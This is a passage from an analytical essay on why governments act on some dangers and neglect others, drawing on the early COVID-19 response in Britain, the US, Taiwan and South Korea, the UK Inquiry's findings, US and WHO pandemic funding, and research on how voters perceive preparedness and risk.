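Several early studies found that countries with higher scores on the index had more deaths. This comparison is misleading because rich countries, which tend to score higher, have older populations and count their dead more completely. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for both and found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, although the United States did far worse than its score implied. A study of 177 countries in the *Lancet* (2022) found no link between preparedness scores and infection rates, but it found fewer infections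 in countries where people trusted their government and one another. The index probably measured something useful, but not what determined how countries fared in the first three months.

### From the first alerts to lockdown

On New Year's Eve, Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, saw a report of a mystery pneumonia in China and texted George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency. Farrar recalls this in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *If anything happens to me, this is what you need to know* (2023), a chapter of his memoir. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in Edinburgh, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that a report from Wuhan had alarmed him from about 8 January.

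China confirmed on 20 January that the virus passed between people, and sealed off Wuhan three days later. On 30 January the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency, its highest formal alarm. By then it knew of 98 cases and no deaths outside China. The declaration obliged governments to do very little, and the WHO advised against restricting travel or trade. Britain's chief medical officers raised their assessment of the risk to the public from low to moderate.

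| 2020 | Taiwan | South Korea | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First checks on travellers from Wuhan | 31 December 2019 | 3 January | 22 January | 17 January |
| First case announced | 21 January | 20 January | 31 January | 21 January |
| Who led the response | Health minister from 23 January | Health minister, then prime minister from late February | Health secretary, then prime minister from 2 March | Health secretary, then vice-president from 26 February |
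| First broad limits on daily life | Early February: longer school holiday | 23 February: start of school term postponed | 16 March: advice to avoid contact; 23 March: lockdown | 16 March: federal advice; 19 March: first statewide stay-at-home order |
| Deaths per million by the end of the year | under 1 | about 18 | about 1,100 | about 1,050 |

In Britain, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) held a first precautionary meeting on 22 January (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). Two days later Hancock chaired the first meeting on the virus of COBR, the committee that handles national emergencies. Simon Stevens, who ran the health service in England, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that COBR's meetings were too large for real discussion and that some departments sent more senior ministers than others. According to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine,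 COBR did not meet during the school holiday in mid-February. Graham Medley, who helped lead the modelling group that advised SAGE, has said it was clear in February that the health service would be overwhelmed, and that civil servants would have known of the concern (BBC, *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*).

On 12 March the government gave up tracing contacts outside hospitals and similar settings, and asked people with a cough or fever to stay at home for a week. By the next day its advisers had realised there were several times as many cases as they had thought. On 16 March Johnson asked everyone to avoid unnecessary contact. That day, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published an estimate that an unchecked epidemic would kill 510,000 people in Great Britain. Schools and pubs closed on 20 March. According to the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents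 that tell the inside story*, 27 million people watched Johnson announce the lockdown on 23 March.

On 29 January Peter Navarro, a trade adviser to President Trump, wrote in a White House memo that the virus could kill half a million Americans. From 2 February Trump barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. But one component of the test that the CDC sent to state laboratories did not work, and federal rules kept other laboratories from using their own tests until 29 February. By then the CDC had tested fewer than 500 people. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC scientist, warned that the virus would spread in the United States and might severely disrupt daily life. Share prices fell, Trump was furious, and the next day he put Vice-President Mike Pence in charge of the federal response.

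South Korea found its first case at almost the same time. It asked companies to develop a test on 27 January and approved one on 4 February. Soon afterwards the virus spread through a large church in Daegu, and daily cases reached 909 on 29 February. By then the country had tested tens of thousands of people, some of them at drive-through sites. New cases fell below 100 a day by mid-March, without a national stay-at-home order.

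### SARS and MERS

Taiwan and South Korea had both handled a coronavirus badly before. SARS, a severe respiratory disease, reached Taiwan in 2003. The authorities locked more than a thousand patients, visitors and staff inside one Taipei hospital, and the outbreak killed dozens of people. A year later the government set up a permanent command centre for epidemics. Taiwan's vice-president in 2020, Chen Chien-jen, was an epidemiologist who had been health minister during SARS.

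In January 2020 Taiwanese officials linked the health insurance database to immigration records so that doctors could see whether a patient had been to Wuhan. They also banned mask exports and then rationed masks. Jason Wang, Chun Ng and Robert Brook (2020) counted at least 124 such measures in five weeks.

South Korea had learned from an outbreak of MERS in 2015. A businessman returned from the Middle East and visited several clinics and hospitals before he was diagnosed, starting an outbreak of 186 cases and 38 deaths. The government at first refused to name the hospitals. The public was angry, and South Korea then created a fast route for approving tests in an emergency and gave contact tracers access to phone locations and card payments. In December 2019, health officials rehearsed their response to an imagined outbreak of an unknown coronavirus brought from China by a family on holiday.

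Earlier outbreaks therefore left governments with legal powers and trained staff, and made leaders more likely to believe the next warning. In the first week of January, officials in Taipei would have put *p*, the probability in the urgency rule that the danger was real, much higher than officials in London did. Experience of earlier outbreaks also led people in Taiwan to accept masks and intrusive tracing.

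Experience of an earlier outbreak wasn't enough to ensure a good response. Canada lost 44 people to SARS and still had around 400 COVID-19 deaths per million in 2020. In Wuhan, officials who remembered SARS reprimanded doctors for warning colleagues. Geography may also have helped Taiwan, which is an island, and South Korea, whose only land border is closed. New Zealand also did very well, with little experience of SARS or MERS.

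Britain and the United States had instead learned from the 2009 swine flu. In July of that year, British planners gave 65,000 deaths as a reasonable worst case, but 457 people died. This may have made the next worst case easier to discount.

### What a week's delay does

An epidemic that grows by a constant percentage each day doubles at regular intervals. If infections double every *d* days, they multiply by 2 to the power of 7/*d* in a week. If restrictions work equally well whenever they start, starting them a week later multiplies the size of the whole wave by the same factor.

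| Doubling time | Growth in a week | Share of the wave avoided by acting a week earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 80% |
| 3.5 days | 4.0 times | 75% |
| 4 days | 3.4 times | 70% |

Ferguson (2023), in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, puts the doubling time of British infections in mid-March 2020 at 3.7 to 4.2 days, so infections were growing by a factor of between three and four each week.

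Suppose that daily infections double every 3.5 days until they reach 25,000, when the government imposes restrictions, and then halve every two weeks. About 125,000 people will have caught the virus before the restrictions begin, and another 500,000 or so will catch it afterwards. If 1 per cent of all those infected die, the wave will kill a little over 6,000 people. If the government imposes the same restrictions a week later, daily infections will have reached 100,000, and the wave will kill about 25,000.

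A government that waits a week also has to keep restrictions in place for longer. Infections must halve two more times to reach the same level, which takes four more weeks. The economic cost starts a week later but is larger.

This was hard for officials to grasp because people who died of COVID-19 had typically caught it about three weeks earlier. One death a day implied about 100 infections a day three weeks before and, after six doublings, 6,400 a day by the time of the deaths. Britain announced its first death on 5 March. In this situation *V*, the value of what a government learns by waiting, is small because the evidence is about three weeks out of date.

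### The findings of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry

The British government set up a public inquiry under Heather Hallett, a former judge. In July 2024 she published the report on its first module, preparedness, and said in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) that there would be another pandemic. The report found that ministers, civil servants and scientists had prepared for the "wrong pandemic", according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. The report also recommended one independent statutory body for preparedness and a UK-wide exercise at least every three years (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024).

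The second report, published in November 2025, covered the decisions of the governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and judged their response "too little, too late". In the chair's statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month". All four governments knew by then that up to 80 per cent of the population might catch the virus in the reasonable worst case, and had growing evidence that their testing and tracing could not cope.

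She blamed officials as well as ministers. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025) mentions misleading assurances from the health department. Hancock had already accepted under oath that the department's preparation was seriously inadequate, according to the inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 November 2023* (2023).

Hallett rejected the claim that the lockdown was wrong. By 23 March the governments had clear advice that hospitals would be overwhelmed without one. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* adds that if the measures of 16 March had come earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. It also estimates that about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July if the lockdown had begun a week earlier.

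### How good is the estimate of 23,000?

The figure comes from Ferguson's team at Imperial, as Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports. It matches a 2021 paper from that team by Edward Knock and colleagues, who worked roughly like this:

1. They built a model of how the virus spread in each region of England, with care homes treated separately.
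2. They adjusted it until it reproduced the recorded deaths, hospital admissions and antibody surveys. This gave them an estimate of how fast the virus was spreading at each date.
3. They moved the fall in transmission that came with the lockdown one week earlier and ran the model again.

In the model, first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400. Even if the model is right, the number of lives saved could have been anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000.

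A reduction of nearly half is smaller than the 70 to 75 per cent in the simple calculation because growth had already slowed between 16 and 23 March. People had begun to stay at home that week, partly on government advice and partly out of fear.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing critics of lockdowns, object that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as established fact. James Phillips, a scientist who worked in Downing Street from April 2020, collects further criticism in *All I want for Christmas is a functional COVID inquiry #1*. He cites the journalist Tom Whipple, who complains that such models assume people would have carried on as usual without an order, and the mathematician Oliver Johnson, who argues that some of the documents the Inquiry cites contradict the claims it uses them to support. Phillips admits to a bias, since he belonged to an informal group of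 scientists, most of whom the Inquiry did not call.

Whipple's complaint is right about many lockdown models but less damaging to this one, because the estimate is based on how people behaved in the week before the lockdown. A better objection is that the model assumes an order on 16 March would have worked as well as the one on 23 March, even though by the later date people had seen another week of news from Italian hospitals. Daily deaths also peaked only about 16 days after the lockdown began, which suggests that infections may have stopped growing shortly before it. Some of the people an earlier lockdown would have saved in the spring might have caught the virus the next winter, before they could get a vaccine.

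An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) goes further and calls the claimed saving not credible. It cites a review of many studies in which lockdowns reduced deaths by just over 3 per cent on average, and another study that found no benefit from acting earlier. These comparisons are also seriously flawed, because governments tended to impose the strictest rules where the epidemic was already worst, which makes the rules look useless. Averages across countries are also a poor guide to how much a week's delay mattered in a country where infections were tripling every week.

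In *Lockdown Redux*, Honigsbaum defends Hallett by arguing that checking the models was never part of her job and that a body like the Royal Society would have done it better. The defence is fair, but it is also a reason to treat 23,000 as one team's estimate. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

### Why ministers waited

**Waiting for confirmed cases.** Britain at first tested mainly people who had come from affected places or had met a known case. Genetic studies later traced the first wave to more than a thousand separate arrivals of the virus, mostly from Spain, France and Italy, with hardly any from China. On 12 March Britain had 590 confirmed cases, but Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 people were infected. His estimate was probably still far too low. The small number of confirmed cases reassured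 officials, though it was mostly a result of how little testing they were doing.

**Planning for flu.** *COVID*, an article on British preparedness, describes how officials applied the lessons of the flu exercises to the new virus in early February. The flu plan encouraged them to see the epidemic as something they could manage and spread out over time but not stop. Phillips calls the claim that Britain prepared for the "wrong pandemic" a convenient excuse, because a flu as severe as the one in 1918 would have been worse than COVID-19. He has a point, since Cygnus had found that Britain was not ready for severe flu either, and COVID-19 gave governments more time between one infection and the next than flu would have. The flu plan explains why officials were slow to consider suppression, but not why they had so few tests or protective gowns.

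In March ministers and advisers warned that people would tire of restrictions that began too early. More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking for the evidence. Hallett found that nobody was clearly accountable for the advice on "behavioural fatigue", partly because several groups inside government were advising on behaviour. Most people complied with the first lockdown, but people grew less careful later, so the worry was not absurd. It resembles Baldwin's belief that voters would not accept rearmament, which he also held without much evidence.

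SAGE gives ministers a consensus view, which keeps them from picking the expert they like best but takes time to reach. Ferguson told the Inquiry that having to agree had delayed the modelling groups' estimates. Pym writes in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that the attempt to contain the virus had failed by 12 March, but the experts did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus had spread. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment, and preferred to wait for the WHO. The government had not told SAGE its goal, so the scientists could not say which policy would achieve it.

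Ministers had serious reasons to hesitate before closing the country, which was enormously expensive and which no modern British government had tried. The economy shrank by about a tenth in 2020, and the government spent hundreds of billions of pounds on wages, loans and health. In January and February, however, the choice between health and the economy was much less stark, because testing, border checks and tracing would have cost a small fraction of this. South Korea's economy shrank by less than 1 per cent in 2020 and Taiwan's grew, both helped by foreign demand for electronics.

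The worst case of 820,000 deaths did not outweigh any of these reasons for delay, perhaps because it had no probability attached. Officials had taken the figure from flu planning, which assumed that half the population would fall ill and 2.5 per cent of those would die. A "reasonable worst case" is by definition a scenario to prepare for rather than the expected outcome. In 1976, by contrast, the lack of a stated probability had favoured action.

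### The case against long restrictions

Some critics opposed the lockdown from the start. Honigsbaum reports that Heneghan and the Oxford epidemiologist Sunetra Gupta told the Inquiry that enough people were immune by March 2020 to make a lockdown unnecessary. The evidence is against this claim. A large survey that summer found antibodies in only about 6 per cent of adults in England, and the virus killed tens of thousands more people the following winter.

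The argument about how long restrictions lasted is much stronger. The risk of death rose steeply with age, so restrictions did the most harm to the young, who were in little danger from the virus. English schools closed to most pupils for months in 2020 and again in early 2021. Children from poorer homes fell further behind, and many patients missed treatment for other illnesses. Jonathan Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, argued throughout that the state had no right to confine healthy people to their homes, and mortality estimates alone can't settle that question. Gupta and others proposed in October 2020 that governments protect the old and let everyone else live normally. They never explained convincingly how to shield millions of old people who live with younger relatives or need carers, but a government that rejects the proposal still has to decide which restrictions are worth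 the harm they cause and explain why.

The Inquiry accepts part of this. It found that none of the four governments entered the first lockdown with a strategy for leaving it, and that they gave too little thought to foreseeable harm to disadvantaged people. Phillips thinks the Inquiry should also have looked properly at alternatives, including Sweden's approach.

Sweden kept schools open for children under 16, along with shops and restaurants, and relied mainly on advice, though it banned gatherings of more than 50 people and visits to care homes. By the end of 2020 about 950 people per million had died of COVID-19, slightly fewer than in Britain, but roughly ten times as many as in Norway or Finland and four times as many as in Denmark. But by several calculations, Sweden's excess deaths over the three years to 2022 were among the lowest in Europe and close to its neighbours'. Swedes reduced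 their contacts considerably without being ordered to, and many live alone, so the same advice might have worked less well elsewhere.

Sweden's commission of inquiry found in February 2022 that relying on voluntary measures had been broadly right and had left people more of their freedom. It also found that the government should have taken stronger action in February and March 2020.

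## Spending on pandemic preparedness since 2005

Writing a pandemic plan costs far less than the laboratories, stockpiles and vaccine factories it relies on, which governments have to keep funding even in years without an outbreak. Since 2005, the US Congress has mostly funded preparedness in bursts, after outbreaks had frightened people.

### Bird flu

In 2005 H5N1, a strain of bird flu, spread from Asia to Europe. It rarely infected people, but more than half of the nearly 150 patients confirmed by the end of that year died. President George W. Bush read a history of the 1918 pandemic that summer. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), Hurricane Katrina had also raised concerns about the country's readiness for disasters in general. On 1 November Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion in emergency funding.

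Congress gave President Bush $3.8 billion for pandemic preparedness in December 2005. A few weeks later, senators told health officials that they wanted to know how the department was using the money it had before they approved more, according to California Healthline's *Senators Question HHS Officials on Flu Preparedness Efforts*. Congress approved another $2.3 billion in 2006, according to CIDRAP's *Congress approves $2.3 billion for pandemic readiness*. The total of $6.1 billion, given in the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007), was 86 per cent of what Bush had requested. The ordinary health budget for the same year included $63.6 million for general preparedness, about a hundredth as much.

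This was a large response to a virus that had not infected any Americans. It also produced a lasting institution, as Downs would have expected. Congress created BARDA in December 2006 to pay companies to develop vaccines and drugs that have no ordinary market, and in 2020 the agency helped pay for several of the COVID-19 vaccines.

### Swine flu and Ebola

The next pandemic came from a different virus, a swine flu that appeared in North America in April 2009. Congress approved about $7.7 billion in June to respond to it. By official estimates, the virus killed about 12,500 Americans, fewer than die in many ordinary flu seasons, though a larger share of the dead were young.

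In Europe, people accused governments of overreacting. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated fewer than one person in ten. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised the WHO and national governments for wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear, and the medical journal *BMJ* reported that some of the WHO's flu advisers had taken money from drug companies. The WHO appointed a review committee under Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 programme. In 2011 the committee criticised the WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret but found no evidence that companies had influenced its decisions. It also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

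Critics who say governments overreacted are relying partly on hindsight, since governments had to order vaccine before they knew how severe the virus was. But Britain's contract with its main supplier had no break clause, so Britain committed itself to the whole purchase at the start, much as President Ford had in 1976. In the United States, most of the vaccine arrived after the autumn wave had peaked, which suggests the country had prepared too little.

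Money then became scarcer. The United States distributed about 85 million N95 masks from its stockpile in 2009 and had replaced few of them by 2020. Federal grants to help states and cities prepare for health emergencies fell from more than $900 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2019. The WHO had cut its budget for outbreaks and crises by about half before Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014 and killed more than 11,000 people. Two patients died in the United States, and Congress approved $5.4 billion within six weeks of President Barack Obama's request. When the Zika virus arrived in 2016, Congress took seven months to approve new money, and officials meanwhile used more than $500 million left over from Ebola funding.

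| Alarm | President's request | Congress approved | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird flu, 2005–06 | $7.1 billion | $6.1 billion | 2 months for the first part, 7 for the rest |
| Swine flu, 2009 | $1.5 billion at first, later more | $7.7 billion, much of it only if needed | 2 months |
| Ebola, 2014 | $6.2 billion | $5.4 billion | 6 weeks |
| Zika, 2016 | $1.9 billion | $1.1 billion | 7 months |
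| COVID-19, first request, 2020 | $2.5 billion | $8.3 billion | 11 days |
| Preparing for the next pandemic, 2022 | $88.2 billion over five years | about $2 billion | 9 months |

The amounts are not adjusted for inflation, and much of the money from 2009 onwards went on fighting the outbreak of the day.

### After COVID-19

In 2022, President Joe Biden requested $88.2 billion to prepare for the next pandemic, about 2 per cent of the roughly $4.6 trillion in COVID-19 relief that Congress had approved in 2020 and 2021. According to Shulman and Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, an earlier version of the Inflation Reduction Act included $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention, but Congress removed the money before passing the bill. The PREVENT Pandemics Act, passed in December 2022, contained about $2 billion in new spending. The United States spent about $3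 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and they find that funding to prevent future pandemics has not risen much since.

In 2022, Republican senators reasonably objected that the government had not accounted for the COVID-19 money it already had. Senators had raised much the same objection about bird flu in 2006, but that time they approved most of the funding request.

The PREVENT Pandemics Act also set up a White House office for pandemic preparedness, which had almost no staff by mid-2025. That May the government cancelled awards worth $766 million to Moderna for vaccines against pandemic flu, including H5N1, which had by then spread through American dairy herds and infected about 70 people. In August it wound down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna makes. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said these vaccines protect poorly against upper-airway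 infections and that he would fund other types. But companies can design an mRNA vaccine within days of getting a virus's genetic sequence, and the COVID-19 ones greatly reduced deaths.

### The Pandemic Fund and the Pandemic Agreement

In 2021 a panel appointed by the G20 group of large economies estimated that the world needed at least $15 billion a year in extra international funding for pandemic preparedness, and proposed a new fund to handle $10 billion of it. Governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022. Its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024, totaled $885 million, less than a tenth of the $10 billion the panel had proposed for a single year.

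The WHO has also lost its largest donor, the United States. President Donald Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, citing the agency's handling of COVID-19 and the size of the American contribution, and it took effect a year later. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion.

The WHO's remaining members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It will be legally binding on the countries that ratify it, but none can do so until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains. Countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences in return for a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Under the agreement, manufacturers in the scheme would offer the WHO 20 per cent of their output during a pandemic,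 at least half of it free.

Poorer countries want this partly because of H5N1. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the virus to the WHO, arguing that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries now want anonymous access to the genetic sequences. The WHO would struggle to collect a share of a company's vaccine without knowing that the company had used the sequence. But registration and contracts could slow research in the first days of an outbreak, when speed matters most.

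In September 2026 negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) should cover. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Two months earlier the WHO's director-general had told them that "the next pandemic will not wait". The original deadline of May 2026 has been moved to May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November. Chatham House, a London research institute, criticises the agreement itself, finding that its guidance on fair access to vaccines and on lasting finance is missing or non-binding.

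### What voters reward

The best-known explanation for this pattern comes from a study of floods and storms, Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They combined records from 3,141 American counties on votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, damage from natural disasters, and federal spending. They sorted the spending by programme into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

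Because counties that get a lot of relief differ from others in many ways, the study compares each county with itself at other elections, after allowing for the national swing. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points in the county, or one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on the vote.

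Healy and Malhotra then looked for why voters did not reward preparedness. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for things like clearing debris. They did not reward preparedness even when a project started and finished within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved credit can't explain much. Larger projects won no more support than small ones. Healy and Malhotra had no data on press coverage, so they could not test whether voters had heard of the projects.

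They also estimated what a dollar of preparedness is worth:

1. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over the previous two presidential terms went with 0.105 per cent less damage in the current one.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion per term, so this saves about $49.4 million.
3. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness costs about $6.7 million, so each dollar prevents $7.37 of damage in one term.
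4. The benefit continues in later terms but shrinks as flood defences wear out. Allowing for 6 per cent wear and 4 per cent interest a year, the total is about $15.

The popular $15 figure is imprecise. The study's margin of error implies a range of about $2 to $13 for step 3. The figure is also an average, and the next project will probably do less good than the best ones already built. The return on a levee is also a poor guide to the return on a vaccine factory. But even if the return were much lower, it would be hard to justify spending sixteen times as much on relief as on preparedness.

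### Do voters dislike preparedness?

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that other researchers have drawn the wrong conclusion from these election results. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the opposite. Majorities of Republicans and of people who distrust the government also put prevention first. In the second survey, they asked separately about natural disasters and public health disasters, and found nearly the same support for spending on prevention for both.

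They also described an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Paying for prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as paying for relief. To check this against real votes, they found 11 referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all referendums put on the ballot by legislatures.

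Eleven referendums is a small sample, and some were held just after a disaster. The online samples were not random. But the main difference between the two studies is that the survey told respondents what the governor had spent. Voters seldom hear about a flood-control grant, while a relief cheque comes in the post. Both studies can therefore be right if people want preparedness but don't notice when a politician provides it. Pandemic preparedness is probably even harder to notice, since a vaccine contract doesn't protect any particular county.

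Politicians also seem to misread voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research showing that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness. People similarly underestimate how many others would pay to fight climate change.

Support for preparedness does fade, though. Between the two surveys by Gilens and colleagues, support for more spending on prevention fell by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, and support for relief fell by 3. In late 2006, about a year after Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The questions differed, but that can't explain the whole drop.

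### The case for spending more

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they care only about people alive today. They use the method that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution:

1. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. From the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, they calculate a risk of about 1.85 per cent over the next decade.
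2. They assume that a programme costing less than $400 billion over the decade would lower that risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. This would save about 180,000 American lives on average.
4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, it is $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost, and most of the assumptions are cautious. The weak point is step 2. If the programme lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 points, it would fail the cost-benefit test, and nobody can measure an effect that small on an event that has never happened. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better guess, though it is also unmeasured.

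Shulman and Thornley also make a more modest argument about pandemics alone, which seems to me stronger. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, the risk is about 1 per cent a year, and cutting it by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year. They estimate that the pandemic measures would cost roughly $30 billion a year, so the measures would only just pay for themselves. They call a cut of a fifth "easily achievable" without really showing it. On the other hand, the $16 trillion estimate assumed 625,000 American deaths, about half the eventual number, and the calculation leaves out worse pandemics and everyone outside the United States. About $12 billion of the annual cost is for a national system to look for new pathogens in waterways and sewage. Without it, the remaining measures would need to cut the risk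 by only about a ninth to pay for themselves.

Shulman and Thornley give several reasons why governments don't do this. People find it hard to grasp how likely or how large a catastrophe would be. Anyone who campaigns for prevention bears much of the burden and gets only a small part of the benefit. Politicians have little to gain, because so few voters know about the risks. The surveys by Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters would be more receptive, but only if somebody told them about the risks. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, a president has about a 96 per cent chance of finishing a four-year term without a new pandemic as bad as COVID-19, whether or not the government has prepared for one.

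## Which explanations fit the historical cases

Most explanations of why governments act on one danger and neglect another rely on some of the nine factors in this table. The COVID-19 column describes Britain, and the last column describes the United States. Another historian might judge several entries differently.

| | Britain and Germany | United States and Germany | Climate | Ozone | Swine flu, 1976 | COVID-19 | Pandemic preparedness |
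| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human adversary | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Visible harm before action | Abroad | Abroad | Some, from 1988 | Ozone hole, no known victims | One death | Deaths in China and Italy | Earlier outbreaks |
| Delay between cause and harm | Years | Years | Decades | Decades | Months | About three weeks | Unknown |
| Recent experience | First World War | First World War | None | None | Flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 | Mild swine flu in 2009 | An outbreak every few years |
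| Cost, and who bears it | High: taxpayers, exporters | High: taxpayers, drafted men | High: fossil fuel producers and users | Low: a few chemical companies | Low: taxpayers | Very high: nearly everyone | Low: taxpayers |
| Ready remedy | Partly | Yes | No cheap one until the 2010s | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Organised opposition | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Strong, then weak | Weak | Weak before the lockdown | Weak |
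| Expert agreement on the danger | Strong | Strong by 1940 | Strong from the 1990s | Moderate until 1988 | Strong that it was possible | Strong by February | Strong |
| Body whose job is to watch | Yes | Yes | From 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These are the approximate dates at which the same governments reached the four levels of response.

| | Acknowledged | On the leaders' agenda | Funded | Acted on at real cost |
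| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain and Germany | 1934 | 1934 | 1934 | 1938 |
| United States and Germany | 1937 | 1937 | 1940 | 1940 |
| Climate, United States | 1965 | 1988 | 1990, for research | Not yet (European Union: 2005) |
| Ozone, United States | 1977 | 1977 | 1990, to help poorer countries | 1987 |
| Swine flu, 1976 | February | March | April | Not required |
| COVID-19, Britain | January 2020 | January, prime minister from March | March | March |
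| Pandemic preparedness | 2005 | 2005 | 2005, then in bursts | No |

Governments accepted a real cost on ozone before they spent much, because a ban needs little public money. The swine flu programme never reached the fourth level because $135 million was a small sum for the federal government.

The delay between cause and harm is the only explanation that matches how fast governments acted. The match is partly unavoidable, because a government cannot take ten years to respond to an epidemic that peaks in ten weeks. Britain took seven weeks to act in 2020, which was still slow compared with the speed of the virus.

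### Does a danger need an enemy?

Daniel Gilbert, a psychologist at Harvard, argued in a newspaper column that the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features. He reprinted it in *It's The End Of The World As We Know It And I Feel Fine* (2006), a post on his publisher's website. In his view, terrorism has all four features and global warming has none:

1. Somebody intends the harm. People worry more about anthrax, which kills almost nobody, than about flu, which he says kills 250,000 to 500,000 people a year.
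2. The threat offends moral feelings. Every society has moral rules about food and sex, but none has one about the chemistry of the air.
3. It threatens people now. They duck when a ball flies at them, but planning for a distant danger is a much newer ability.
4. It arrives suddenly. Drivers in Los Angeles put up with traffic that thickened over decades, but would have revolted if it had happened in a day.

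Gilbert gave no data, and wrote that the answers "came quickly" when an editor asked him the question. But history offers a check on his claim that the United States would make fighting climate change its top priority if a "brutal dictator" had inflicted it on the country. Britain faced Hitler from 1933, yet its government kept protecting normal trade until March 1938. In the United States, Congress paid for rearmament in 1940 but not in 1937. Hitler was in power in both years, so his existence can't explain the difference, but the fall of France can.

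Ozone depletion is an even clearer counterexample. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 even though nobody intended the harm, using the sprays broke no moral rule, the damage was decades away, and the ozone was thinning too slowly for anyone to notice.

Still, Britain spent 7 per cent of its national income on defence in the last year before the war, and no government has made a comparable effort on climate. Having an enemy may therefore do more to increase a country's eventual effort than to make it start sooner. Unlike climate change, an enemy can also deliberately mislead governments, as Hitler did when he persuaded Chamberlain in person that he would keep his word.

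### Dread

There is much better evidence than Gilbert's column that people's fears don't match the size of a risk. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviewed about ten years of surveys in which people rated hazards on a list of characteristics. Some characteristics tended to occur together. One group, called "dread", describes hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on them. Another, called "unknown", describes hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects.

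In one early survey of 30 hazards, people's ratings of dread, and of how likely an accident was to be fatal, predicted their judgements of risk almost perfectly. Members of the League of Women Voters and students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth. X-rays also involve radiation, but people found them familiar and dreaded them much less. A repeat of the survey work in 1987 gave similar results.

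These are surveys, so they show that dread and perceived risk are correlated but not which causes the other. Someone may call nuclear power dreadful because they already think it is dangerous.

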